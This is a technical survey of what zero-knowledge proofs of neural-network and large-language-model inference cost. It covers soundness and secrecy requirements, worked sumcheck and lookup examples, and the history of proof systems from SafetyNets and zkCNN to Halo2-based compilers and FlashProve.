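# The cost of zero-knowledge proofs for large language models

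## What a proof of inference states and how its cost is measured

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Zero-knowledge machine learning, or zkML, applies these proofs to neural networks. Whoever runs a model can prove that an output came from one fixed set of weights (the numbers that training produced) while keeping the weights secret. Checking such a proof usually takes between a few seconds and a minute on an ordinary processor. Producing it takes longer. The fastest systems of autumn 2026 take roughly 40 to 95 times as long as the model itself takes for the same text, and most earlier systems were far slower.

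### The claim

Two AI agents might negotiate a contract for different owners, each running on a model that its owner keeps secret because an opponent with a copy could rehearse the negotiation in advance. If one owner says that an independent auditor has examined her model and that today's offer came from it, the other side sees only text and cannot verify either claim. Customers of AI companies have a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a user today cannot tell whether a routing service has replaced the advertised model with a cheaper one, or whether an attacker has tampered with the reply.

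To prove anything about a secret model, the owner first publishes a commitment C, a short value computed from the weights W that fixes them, so that she cannot substitute other weights later. Let x be the prompt, y the reply, and F the exact procedure that turns weights and a prompt into a reply. The claim is then:

> The prover knows weights W that match the commitment C, and y = F(W, x).

F has to cover more than the network's arithmetic. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so in *Sable*, a proof system for open models, Solberg (2026) writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where r is a random seed that the server did not choose. A server that could choose r could try seeds until it got a reply its operator wanted. Solberg also includes the stopping rule in the claim. Without it, any opening part of a valid reply would also be valid. If an agent's model wrote "we accept,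 provided that delivery is free", the agent could send only "we accept" with a valid proof.

The verifier also needs the right commitment C and the right prompt x. Solberg requires that the commitment never come from the server. For an open model, anyone can recompute C from the published weights. For a secret one, someone else (here the auditor) has to vouch that C belongs to the model she examined, since the proof cannot establish that. Checking the prompt is harder in a negotiation, because it contains the owner's private instructions. Solberg has the client reject any proof over a text whose beginning is hidden. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead commits to the operator's hidden prompts together with the weights, so a verifier can confirm that the prompts have not changed without learning what they are.

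Even a complete proof leaves the owner some freedom. Song points out that it shows only that she has a correct computation, not which machine ran it or when. She can consult other models before running the committed one. If she controls part of x, she can also try many versions of it and send the reply she likes best.

### Soundness, zero knowledge and succinctness

A proof system is sound if a prover has only a negligible probability of getting the verifier to accept a false statement, no matter how the prover departs from the protocol. Solberg puts the error of Sable's protocol at 2⁻¹⁰³ per round. Making Q attempts multiplies a cheater's chance of success by at most Q, so even after 2⁶⁰ attempts the chance is at most about 2⁻⁴³. Song requires a stronger property, knowledge soundness, under which a prover who passes the check must hold the weights and the computation, and the mere existence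 of suitable weights is not enough.

The counterpart to soundness is completeness, which means that an honest prover succeeds. Completeness also matters for secrecy.

Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true. The usual test is whether someone without the secret could have convincingly imitated the verifier's view of the exchange. For a commercial model, the secret includes more than the weights. Song's list of what must stay hidden includes the number and width of the layers, the number formats, the hidden prompts, the model's private reasoning and every intermediate value. The proof's size, when it arrives and whether the prover can finish it must not depend on any of these. If hidden values sometimes prevent an honest prover from finishing a proof, each failure leaks a little information about them.

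A proof is succinct if it is much shorter than the computation and checking it is much faster than redoing the computation. Anthropic calls its own system a zk-SNARK, which stands for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge." "Non-interactive" means that the prover sends one message and the verifier does not have to reply.

None of these properties implies the others. If an owner hands over her weights and lets the other side rerun the model, soundness is excellent, but the weights are no longer secret and checking takes as much computation as the original run. An empty message is short and reveals nothing, but it also proves nothing. Sable is sound, but its proofs take up 106 to 477 MiB and are not zero-knowledge. The leak comes from opening the commitment, which the prover does to show that the values used in a proof agree with the committed data. Each proof opens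 every column of weights at 153 random places in an encoded copy, and half of that copy is enough to reconstruct the column. A client who keeps T proofs has seen a fraction 1 − e^(−153T/2²²) of the copy, which passes one half at about 19,000 proofs. Because of this leak, Solberg restricts Sable to models whose weights are already public, and neither of the two bargaining owners could use it safely for long.

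### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that several later sections use for comparison, has 32 billion parameters, or weights, in 64 layers and represents each token by 5,120 numbers. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, in which every layer multiplies each token's list by large tables of weights. The amount of this computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The model also applies non-linear functions between the multiplications, such as the exponentials that turn scores into proportions.

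Attention is the step in which the model combines information from different tokens. It computes a score for each token against itself and every token before it, so S tokens need S(S+1)/2 scores, and each layer repeats this in several parallel "heads". Qwen2.5-32B has 40 heads in each of its 64 layers, so a text of 4,096 tokens needs about 21 billion scores. A text of 16,384 tokens, four times as long, needs about 344 billion, sixteen times as many. The weight tables account for most of the work at short lengths, but at 16,384 tokens attention is about half of the work in Solberg's proofs.

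A model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt at once. In decoding, it generates the reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. *How fast can an LLM go?* explains that decoding uses hardware inefficiently because each step fetches the weights, plus stored values for every earlier token in every layer, to compute one token per conversation. Unless many conversations share the step, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

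The prover can run the prompt and reply through the network together, because the reply already exists when it starts, and check at each position that the next token is correct. Solberg's prover handles a prompt of P tokens and a reply of G tokens in one pass over P + G − 1 positions (the last token is not needed as input). Proving a reply resembles prefill in this respect, and the apparent overhead of a proof depends considerably on whether it is compared with prefill or decoding.

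Some models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 small sub-networks, called experts, in every layer and sends each token to 8 of them. The parameters a token uses are its active parameters, and a prover need only account for those. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes proofs of a model with 400 billion parameters on one graphics processor (GPU), which is possible because only about 17 billion parameters are active for any token.

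### Why proving costs more than running

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give four reasons why proving a computation is orders of magnitude slower than running it.

One source of the cost is the arithmetic. Proof systems work in a finite field, the integers modulo a prime p, where sums and products wrap around at p as hours do at twelve. AI chips get their speed from multiplying numbers of 8 or 16 bits. Field elements have 31 to 64 bits in recent systems and about 256 in older designs, and one 256-bit multiplication takes many smaller ones. Xia and colleagues add that, until very recently, provers did not use the tensor cores, the part of a GPU built for AI. Smaller fields are faster, but values can more easily reach p. In Sable, p is about 2³¹, and one entry of a matrix product can reach 2²⁹. If any value could pass p and wrap around, a cheating prover might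 satisfy the equations with a wrong computation, so Solberg has to prove a bound for every intermediate quantity.

Field arithmetic also rules out floating-point numbers, which models normally use. Floating-point rounding depends on the order of the additions, which changes with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once, so the same prompt can give slightly different results. Provers therefore quantize the model, replacing its numbers with integers or fixed-point numbers of few bits. Song objects that the proof then covers a substitute for the model being served. On a long text the two models will eventually choose different tokens, and an honest provider will be unable to prove its reply. Solberg accepts this but concludes that the provider should serve the quantized model in the first place. That is coherent, but it shifts the burden from the prover to the users,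 who get a slightly different model.

Another reason is the witness, the collection of all intermediate values, because the prover must account for every one. Ordinary inference discards most of them within microseconds. For one text of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg counts about 600 billion field elements, or about 19 per model parameter. The burden is greater for training. Xia and colleagues cite a prover that allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total for a single fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, around 200 times the size of the model at 16 bits per weight. It fits on an 80 GB card only because it processes one layer at a time. Matrix products are comparatively easy to prove with sumcheck, a protocol that reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about one value. Non-linear functions are harder. For these the prover uses a lookup argument, a proof that every pair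 of input and output appears in a fixed table, and Solberg's example needs 700 billion lookups.

The prover then commits to all of this data. Depending on the design, it either encodes and hashes each table of values or multiplies each value by a point on an elliptic curve and adds up the results. In an example from Xia and colleagues, committing to and proving 2²⁸ numbers, about 1.1 GB, took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. At that rate, Solberg's 600 billion elements would take twelve days. His GPU prover finished the whole proof in under seven minutes with a different protocol, so the twelve-day estimate is better evidence that commitment is a large part of the work than of how long it has to take.

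The remaining reason is data movement. When the witness outgrows the GPU's memory, the prover has to move it to and from the host computer or recompute parts of it. This took at most 8% of the proving time in the systems where Xia and colleagues could time it. Memory capacity was a more serious limit. A fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-parameter model did not fit on a 40 GB card, but finished in 327 seconds on an 80 GB card.

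### The quantities researchers report

Papers on zkML describe cost with half a dozen numbers, but few report all of them. The table shows what each number measures and its value for FlashProve, Anthropic's prover, on the 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick. The accuracy figure comes from Solberg's comparison of the two systems, and the other figures come from Pogorelec.

| Quantity | What it covers | FlashProve |
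|---|---|---|
| One-time commitment | Fixing the weights, once per model | About 39 minutes, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving time | Work for each request once the reply exists | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU |
| Peak memory | The most the prover needs at once | One 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB on the host |
| Proof size | What the verifier downloads for each request | 18.78 MB |
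| Verification time | Checking one proof | 17 s on 24 processor threads, 21 s on one |
| Accuracy lost | Difference between the integer model and the original | A different top-ranked token at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text |

The one-time commitment should be listed separately. Its 39 minutes are negligible per request when spread over 16 million requests, but they make up most of the total time for an agent that will negotiate only once. Xia and colleagues measured a one-off setup of 295 to 460 seconds on another system, DeepProve, compared with 270 seconds for a proof of a short text.

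Overhead is proving time divided by the time the same computation takes without a proof, so it depends heavily on the baseline used. Solberg's overhead of 41 to 50 is relative to his own server for the integer model. Xia and colleagues use a 16-bit floating-point run on the same GPU as their baseline. FlashProve's overhead of 72, or 94 at the heaviest load, is relative to vLLM, a widely used serving program, on eight H100s, and Song notes that the comparison is with prefill. FlashProve's figures also compare GPU time rather than elapsed time. At an overhead of 72, one GPU generating proofs takes about 576 times as long as the eight GPUs serving the model.

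Dividing proving time by the number of active parameters and tokens gives a steadier unit for comparing systems. FlashProve's 111 tokens per second, with 16.15 billion active parameters by Solberg's count, comes to about 0.56 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token. The unit still does not account for differences in hardware, security level or text length.

None of these figures gives the time that a single client waits. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) quotes the project's own measurement that one H100 takes 221 to 226 seconds to prove a batch of 24 requests, each up to 1,024 tokens long. At 223 seconds per batch, that is about 9 seconds per request, which measures throughput, the rate at which the machine completes work. The requests are processed together, so each has a latency, the wait for a finished proof, of 223 seconds. If requests arrive every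 9.3 seconds, just often enough to keep the GPU busy, the first request in a batch waits another 214 seconds for the batch to fill.

A bargaining agent in a hurry would ask for a batch of one to shorten the wait. The same card then processes only 17.41 tokens per second, so 1,024 tokens take 59 seconds, and the other side needs another 17 to 21 seconds to check the result. A batch of one also uses over six times as much GPU time per token, which would raise the overhead from 72 to about 460.

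## Proofs of matrix products and image classifiers, 2013 to 2021

In 1992, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published sumcheck, a protocol for checking very long sums, to address questions in complexity theory. It suits matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's arithmetic, because every entry of a matrix product is a sum.

### Checking a 2 × 2 product

If C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B, each entry of C is

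> C_ij = Σ_k A_ik · B_kj

where k runs over the n columns of A. Computing all of C this way takes n³ multiplications. Spot checks of a few entries would be cheaper but would rarely catch a prover who changed only one.

Sumcheck therefore starts by spreading each entry over many points. Number the rows and columns of a 2 × 2 matrix A as 0 and 1. Exactly one polynomial a(x, y) is linear in x, linear in y and equal to A_xy whenever x and y are 0 or 1. This polynomial is the multilinear extension of A. It also has values at points such as (3, 5), which correspond to no position in the matrix and depend on all four entries. If two matrices differ in even one entry, their extensions differ at almost every point of a large field, so one random point is nearly always enough to tell them apart. The extensions of A, B and C obey the same rule as the entries:

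> c(x, y) = a(x, 0) · b(0, y) + a(x, 1) · b(1, y)

Both sides are linear in x and in y and agree wherever x and y are 0 or 1, so they agree everywhere.

In an example using the integers modulo 101, A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover correctly claims that C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The extensions are a(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y, b(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y and c(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy.

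1. The verifier picks a random point, say (3, 5), and computes c(3, 5) = 166, which is 65 modulo 101. The two products on the right-hand side should therefore add up to 65.
2. The prover replaces the summation index with a variable X and sends the polynomial g(X) = a(3, X) · b(X, 5) = (7 + X)(10 + 2X) = 70 + 24X + 2X².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166, again 65 modulo 101.
4. The verifier picks a random value for X, say 10, and finds g(10) = 510, or 5 modulo 101. It then computes a(3, 10) = 17 and b(10, 5) = 30 from the matrices themselves. Their product is also 510, so it accepts.

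Suppose the prover changes the last entry of C from 50 to 51. At (3, 5), the extension of the false matrix equals 181, or 80 modulo 101. The values of the correct g at 0 and 1 add up to 65, so sending it would fail at step 3. The prover can instead send g*(X) = 70 + 39X + 2X², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 80 modulo 101. But at X = 10, g* equals 660, or 54 modulo 101. The verifier's own calculation still gives 5, so the verifier rejects the proof.

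The prover has to send its polynomial before it learns the random 10, because otherwise it could pick a false polynomial with the right value there. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so a cheater passes step 4 with probability at most 2/101. The false and true matrices could also agree at the first random point, again with probability at most 2/101. The combined risk of up to about 4% is too high for practical use, but it shrinks as the field grows.

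For larger matrices, the index k has log₂ n bits, and the protocol has one round for each bit, so a sum of 1,024 terms takes ten rounds. In each round, the prover sums over the remaining bits and sends a polynomial in the current bit. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the value left over from the previous round, then replaces the bit with a random field element. The number of terms halves each round, so the prover does about twice as much work in total as in the first round. The verifier's main work is evaluating a, b and c at one point each, which takes time roughly proportional to the number of entries, n².

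### The prover's cost for matrix products

*Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) showed that proving a matrix product can add little work for the prover. The prover can multiply two n × n matrices with any algorithm, and if that takes time T(n), computing and proving the product takes T(n) + O(n²). The extra work grows only with the number of entries. On a workstation of that time, multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 integer matrices took 2.17 seconds and the proof took another 0.03 seconds. For 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, the multiplication took 18.23 seconds and the proof 0.13 seconds, so the proof's share fell from about 1.4% of the multiplication time to 0.7%.

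General methods were much slower on the same task. When Thaler treated a 512 × 512 product as an ordinary circuit of additions and multiplications, his prover needed about 38 seconds, while multiplying the matrices without a proof took 1.5 seconds. The best earlier implementation had taken more than two and a half hours. Much of the later progress with neural networks also came from finding protocols for particular operations instead of breaking them into gates.

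Thaler's overhead of 1% is far lower than the factor of 40 to 95 for the systems of 2026, mainly because his verifier holds both matrices. Nothing is secret, so the prover needs no commitment, and there are no non-linear functions. His baseline was also a simple sequential program on a CPU, much slower than today's AI chips, and doing the same 1,024 × 1,024 product in the finite field took 9.11 seconds instead of 2.17.

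### Chaining layers with GKR

At the end of the example, the verifier computed b(10, 5) = 30 from B. In a neural network, B would usually be the output of an earlier layer, which the verifier does not have. The prover can instead state that the value is 30, and the next sumcheck has to establish that claim. The verifier works backward from the output to the input until the remaining claim is about data it can check.

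Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum described this idea in 2008 for any circuit that consists of layers of additions and multiplications, and the protocol bears their initials, GKR. Number the layers from the output, and let V_i be the multilinear extension of the values in layer i. For any point z,

> V_i(z) = Σ eq(z, p) · [ add(p, u, w) · (V_{i+1}(u) + V_{i+1}(w)) + mult(p, u, w) · V_{i+1}(u) · V_{i+1}(w) ]

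The sum runs over all gates p in layer i and all pairs of gates u and w in the layer that feeds it. The function add is 1 if gate p adds the outputs of u and w, and 0 otherwise, and mult does the same for multiplication. The factor eq(z, p) is 1 if z = p and 0 for every other gate, which lets the formula extend to points that are not gates. A sumcheck on this sum leaves two claims about V_{i+1}, each at a different random point. To avoid doubling the number of claims at every layer, the prover sends the polynomial that V_{i+1} follows along the line through both points. The verifier then picks one random point on that line, which leaves a single claim for the next layer.

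For a circuit with S gates in d layers, the prover and verifier exchange only about d · log S field elements. The bottleneck was the prover's running time, which according to Thaler is proportional to S³ for a naive prover. Thaler, Cormode and Mitzenmacher had already reduced this to S log S, and in 2013 Thaler reduced it further, to S, for circuits with regular wiring. According to Solberg, a later system called Libra achieved linear time for general circuits and added zero knowledge.

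GKR suits neural networks because they are layered, and also because the prover does not have to commit to the values between input and output, which the verifier never sees. However, the protocol handles only additions and multiplications, and networks also need other functions.

### SafetyNets: a known network with squared activations

Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) present *SafetyNets* as, to their knowledge, the first verifiable system for neural networks on an untrusted cloud. A client sends a batch of inputs to a server and needs to verify that the server did not use a network that takes less computation. *SafetyNets* combines Thaler's protocol for matrix products with a new sumcheck for the activation functions, the non-linear steps between the products.

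The usual activation in image classifiers was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. No low-degree polynomial does this over a useful range, so Ghodsi and colleagues trained networks that square each value instead. They also replaced max pooling with sum pooling, which adds the values in a small region of the image instead of keeping only the largest. The client computes the final softmax, which turns scores into proportions, on its own machine.

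The largest network in SafetyNets recognized speech and had three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons, or about 12 million weights. Proving added 5% to the server's running time on an Intel Core i7-4600U, a laptop processor. The client could check the proof 8 to 82 times faster than it could run the network, and the proof for a batch of 2,048 inputs was smaller than 8 KB. Using squared activations reduced accuracy only slightly on these small tasks, and the handwriting network classified 99.4% of digits correctly.

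The 5% is relative to running the same integer network with squares, so it excludes the overhead of converting an ordinary network. It also assumes the client knows all the weights, because the client checks every claim about them itself. In the example above, the last step gave the verifier a(3, 10) = 17. If A were secret, this would reveal one linear equation in its four entries, and a few more proofs would be enough to solve for all four. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, a 2023 survey, gives this last round as the reason plain sumcheck is not zero-knowledge.

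Squaring also limits the depth of the network, because the number of digits roughly doubles at each layer. Ghodsi and colleagues already needed a 127-bit prime for two of their three tasks. An 8-bit number squared 15 times would have about 262,000 bits. Ordinary integer networks avoid this growth by rounding after each layer, but rounding, like ReLU, is not a low-degree polynomial.

### vCNN, ZEN and Mystique: hidden weights

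Between 2020 and 2021, three groups published proofs that kept the weights secret and handled realistic activations. Lee and colleagues' vCNN (2020) concentrated on convolution, in which a network slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image and takes a weighted sum at every position. In one dimension, convolution is the same as multiplying polynomials. Sliding (4, 5) over (1, 2, 3), with the kernel in reverse order, gives the coefficients of

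> (1 + 2X + 3X²)(4 + 5X) = 4 + 13X + 22X² + 15X³

An ordinary circuit needs six multiplications for this. In vCNN each wire carries a whole polynomial, so one multiplication gate is enough. Lee's group used conventional constraints for ReLU and pooling, and joined the two kinds of proof (Balbás, Fiore and colleagues, 2023, *Modular Sumcheck Proofs with Applications to Machine Learning and Image Processing*).

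This approach was complete but slow. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists 8 hours on a quad-core Intel i5 to prove one run of VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, and 19.4 seconds to check the proof. The approach also would not have helped much with language models. According to *zkVC* (2025), which concerns proofs of matrix products, vCNN reduces the number of constraints by adding variables, but the number of added variables grows too much for matrix products.

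Feng and colleagues' ZEN (2021) changed the network's number format but kept the proof system. General-purpose systems of that time described a computation as a long list of equations with one multiplication each. Balbás and colleagues credit ZEN with a quantization method that needs far fewer equations, which made proofs faster and public parameters smaller. ZEN still expressed convolutions as general-purpose equations and had no dedicated sumcheck for them.

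Mystique (Weng et al., 2021) instead has the prover and verifier first create correlated random numbers through vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), which keep the prover from changing its secret values later. The prover handles matrix products in field arithmetic and non-linear functions on individual bits, and proves that the two representations agree. These proofs are interactive and convince only the verifier who took part, so a model owner who wanted to convince ten negotiating partners would have to repeat the work with each one.

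### zkCNN: sumcheck with secrecy and ReLU

In *zkCNN*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2021) returned to GKR. Unlike SafetyNets, *zkCNN* keeps the weights secret behind a commitment and supports networks with ReLU and max pooling. It also lets a gate take inputs from any layer, whereas plain GKR allows only the adjacent one, so the weights of a late layer would have to pass through all the earlier layers first.

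For convolution they used the Fourier transform, which turns the multiplication of polynomials into a multiplication of individual numbers. The prover transforms the image and the kernel, multiplies the results entry by entry and transforms back. In a finite field, the transform of N values c_j is

> t_i = Σ_j ω^(i·j) · c_j

where ω is a field element whose powers repeat after N steps. This is a sum, so sumcheck applies, but the table of factors ω^(i·j) has N² entries. Filling it in would cost far more than the transform. The proof, however, only needs one random combination of the table's rows. If the random point has the coordinates r_0, r_1 and so on, one for each bit of the row number, the entry for column j is

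> f(j) = Π_k (1 − r_k + r_k · ω^(j·2^k))

The last factor takes only two different values as j varies, the one before it takes four, and so on up to N. The prover starts with the last factor and reuses each shorter table to build the next, which gives all N values in about 2N steps. Computing the transform takes time proportional to N log N, so proving the transform adds less work than computing it, at least for large N.

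Image classifiers usually convolve many input channels, such as the three colors of a photograph, and add up the results. Because the transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, the prover can add the channels before the inverse transform and prove that transform only once.

Balbás and colleagues criticize this design for its overhead in practice. It needs three proofs for every convolution, and the prover has to pad the kernel, which is often as small as 3 × 3, with zeros to the size of the image. In 2023 they instead rearranged the image into a matrix and applied Thaler's protocol, which made proofs of a single convolution 5 to 10 times smaller and, for small kernels, sped up the prover by a similar factor.

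ReLU needs the sign of a number, which the prover supplies as part of the witness. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) writes the function as sign times absolute value. Let s be 1 for a negative number and 0 otherwise, and let b_0, b_1 and so on be the bits of its absolute value. The proof then has to establish that

> z = (1 − 2s) · Σ_k 2^k · b_k, and ReLU(z) = (1 − s) · Σ_k 2^k · b_k

For z = −5, s is 1 and the bits are those of 5, so the output is 0. The prover could cheat by supplying a "bit" such as 7, so each bit b must also satisfy b · (1 − b) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1. All of these are additions and multiplications, which GKR can handle. But the witness grows by perhaps 16 or 32 values for every number that passes through ReLU.

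The comparisons in max pooling also require splitting numbers into bits. ReLU followed by max pooling over four numbers returns the largest of them, or zero if all four are negative. To prove the result, it is enough to show that the output is at least zero and at least as large as each of the four numbers, and that it equals one of them or zero. Liu's group used one circuit for both functions. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, this circuit decomposes each number only once.

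Liu and colleagues reported that a proof for a version of VGG16 with 15 million parameters took 88.3 seconds to make and 59.3 milliseconds to check, and was 341 KB in size. Their preprint from May 2021, about half a year earlier, had given 163 seconds, 172 milliseconds and 230 KB. They could also prove the secret network's accuracy on 20 public images, which is useful to a buyer who cares more about the network's quality than about a single answer.

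*zkCNN* (2021) reports in its abstract a 1,264-fold speedup over earlier systems. According to the accompanying talk, this is an estimate against vCNN, and it implies that vCNN would have needed about 31 hours. With the 8 hours listed in the 2025 survey, the ratio would be closer to 330. Either way, the time fell from hours to a minute and a half. For LeNet-5, a much smaller network, the talk gives a 213-fold speedup over ZEN on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color images.

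SafetyNets had handled a network of nearly the same size with 5% extra work. Most of the difference comes from zkCNN's support for secrecy, ReLU and a standard architecture. *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer prover that took 12.6 seconds for VGG16, about ten times as long as plain inference on a CPU. zkCNN took 6.7 times as long as the newer prover, or roughly 70 times as long as plain CPU inference. Its overhead would be much larger relative to a GPU, which would have run such a small network far faster than a CPU.

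zkCNN's secrecy covers the weights and not the shape of the network. Proofs of this kind reveal the number and order of the layers, the kernel sizes and the connections between layers, according to an announcement by IACR (2025), the International Association for Cryptologic Research, of a scheme that hides them. A bargaining agent's opponent would learn which type of model it faces.

### What language-model provers kept

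Most provers for large models still chain sumchecks backward from the output and pair them with a separate commitment, as Xia and colleagues describe. Thaler's method for matrix products is almost unchanged, and these products matter even more in a transformer than in an image classifier. The proofs no longer include a Fourier transform, because the standard transformer has no large convolutions. Bit decomposition is also no longer central, mostly because of softmax.

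ReLU chooses between two cases, and one bit determines which. Softmax computes an exponential for every score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials in its row. The exponential of a 16-bit score can also be expressed with bits, as a product of 16 constants, each included or left out according to one bit. But multiplying them takes 15 steps, and the prover has to round after each one to keep the numbers short. Each rounding needs its own bits, so a single score would add well over 200 values to the witness, even before the division.

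Qwen2.5-32B computes 344 billion attention scores on a text of 16,384 tokens. Representing the 16 bits of each score would take 5.5 trillion field elements, about nine times Solberg's entire witness for that text, even without the exponentials. Later provers therefore look up each exponential, or a few pieces of it, in a fixed table. Softmax is still slow to prove with these tables. In one comparison of table-based proofs, by Hao and colleagues, ReLU took 2.1 seconds and 30 MB on a cloud server, while softmax took 87 seconds and 816 MB.

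## Compiling networks into general-purpose circuits, 2022 to early 2024

Neural-network proofs began using lookup tables through general-purpose proof systems, which cryptocurrency developers had built to prove arbitrary programs. The most important of these for neural networks was Halo2, from the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash. Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues chose it for *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), partly because it had a larger community of developers. The older format, a list of equations with one multiplication each, also expressed networks less efficiently. According to *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models* (Li, Liang and Dong), Kang's group proved a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs, by using lookup tables and reusing parts of the circuit for several layers.

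With a general-purpose proof system, researchers don't have to design a new protocol for each type of layer. A compiler translates the finished network into a circuit, much as ordinary compilers translate programs into machine code. This approach made proofs of recommendation systems and small language models possible, but generating them took a lot of time and especially memory.

### The grid

A Halo2 circuit is a grid of field elements, and the number of rows has to be a power of two. The prover fills the cells with the inputs, the weights and every intermediate value. *ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024), which presents a compiler from Daniel Kang's group, describes three kinds of rules for the cells.

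A custom gate requires some polynomial in the cells of a row to equal zero. In a grid with 13 columns, a row can hold six inputs x, six weights y and a result z, with the gate

> z − (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x₆y₆) = 0

An extra column, the selector, switches the gate on or off in each row. In the smallest GPT-2 model, which represents each token by 768 numbers, computing one output of a 768 × 768 weight matrix takes 128 such rows, plus a few more to add the partial sums. A copy constraint requires two cells anywhere in the grid to be equal, which lets one layer's output serve as the next layer's input. A lookup constraint requires a group of cells in a row to appear in a fixed table.

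The same function can have several layouts, and the best one depends on the rest of the grid. Chen and colleagues give the example of a grid with 10 columns and 2²⁰ rows, 100 of them empty, that needs one more 16-bit ReLU. A lookup table would add three columns, each 2²⁰ cells long. Using the grid's existing gates to split the number into bits is more efficient, because it takes only 32 of the empty rows. For 2¹⁸ ReLUs, lookups are more efficient because they would need 2¹⁸ rows, while splitting the numbers into bits would need 2²³.

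### How a lookup works

Suppose a prover using Halo2 has to show that every value in column A = (3, 1, 3, 1) appears in the table S = (0, 1, 2, 3).

1. The prover sorts A into A′ = (1, 1, 3, 3), so that equal values are next to each other.
2. It rearranges the table into S′ = (1, 0, 3, 2), so that the first copy of each value in A′ is beside the same value in S′.
3. A gate checks that every cell of A′ equals either the cell of S′ beside it or the cell of A′ above it. The first cell has nothing above it and must match S′.
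4. The verifier picks random numbers β and γ, and the prover shows that the product of all (A_i + β)(S_i + γ) equals the product of all (A′_i + β)(S′_i + γ). This is almost certain to fail unless A′ and S′ are rearrangements of A and S.

If A contained a 7, the first 7 in A′ would have to sit beside a 7 from the table, which has none. For a function such as the exponential, each table entry is a pair (x, f(x)). The prover first uses another random number θ to combine each pair into a single number, x + θ·f(x).

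Each lookup therefore adds three columns: A′, S′ and a running product. The table also has to fit in the grid, which limits its precision. Softmax needs more than one table, because a single table for a whole row of scores would be impossibly large. Chen and colleagues first subtract the largest score, then look up each exponential and divide it by the sum. Integer division would round nearly every result to zero, so they multiply the numerator by a scale factor before dividing. If the exponentials are 5, 3 and 2, the first share is 5/10, and a scale factor of 1,000 makes the result 500, which stands for 0.5.

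### Commitments on elliptic curves

The verifier never sees the grid. For each column, the prover finds the polynomial whose values at N fixed points are the column's N cells, and commits to that polynomial. With coefficients c₀, c₁ and so on, the commitment is

> C = c₀·G₀ + c₁·G₁ + … + c_{N−1}·G_{N−1}

where the G_i are public points on an elliptic curve. This sum is a multi-scalar multiplication, or MSM. C is a single point, a few dozen bytes, however long the column is.

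In the KZG scheme, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, G_i is sⁱ·G for a secret number s that nobody should know, so C hides the polynomial's value at s. To open a commitment to f(X) = 3 + 2X + X² at X = 4, the prover states that f(4) = 27. If this is true, f(X) − 27 is divisible by X − 4, and the quotient is X + 6. The prover commits to this quotient, and the verifier checks that f(s) − 27 = (s − 4)(s + 6) with a pairing, an operation on curve points that can test one multiplication between hidden numbers.

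Anyone who knew the secret s could open a commitment to a false value. Chen and colleagues used public parameters from a ceremony with over 75 participants. These parameters are safe as long as at least one participant deleted their share of the secret. Halo2 also supports a scheme without a secret, the inner-product argument (IPA), but its verification time is proportional to the column's length. For MobileNet, an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, verification took 3.34 seconds with IPA and 18 milliseconds with KZG.

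### Why memory runs out first

The prover checks a gate in all rows at once. If the gate's polynomial is zero at all N row points, it is divisible by X^N − 1, and the prover has to compute and commit to the quotient. Gates multiply columns, so a gate's polynomial has a higher degree than any one column. For gates of degree d, the prover needs each column's values at about (d − 1)·N points instead of N. It computes these values with a number-theoretic transform (NTT), the finite-field version of the Fourier transform that zkCNN used for convolutions.

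For a grid with N_a private and N_i public columns, L lookups and m copy constraints (counted by column), Chen and colleagues give the number of transforms of length N as

> n = N_i + N_a + 3L + (m + d − 3)/(d − 2)

The prover also computes n + 1 transforms at the longer length and, with KZG, n + d − 1 MSMs. For a grid with 13 private columns, one public column, six lookups, m = 13 and d = 5, that makes 37 short transforms, 38 long ones and 41 MSMs. A transform takes N·log N steps, so doubling the rows slightly more than doubles the work. The MSM work grows a little more slowly, because a longer column lets the prover share more work between entries. But with 2²⁵ rows, each full-size entry still takes about a dozen curve additions, and each addition takes about ten multiplications of 256-bit numbers.

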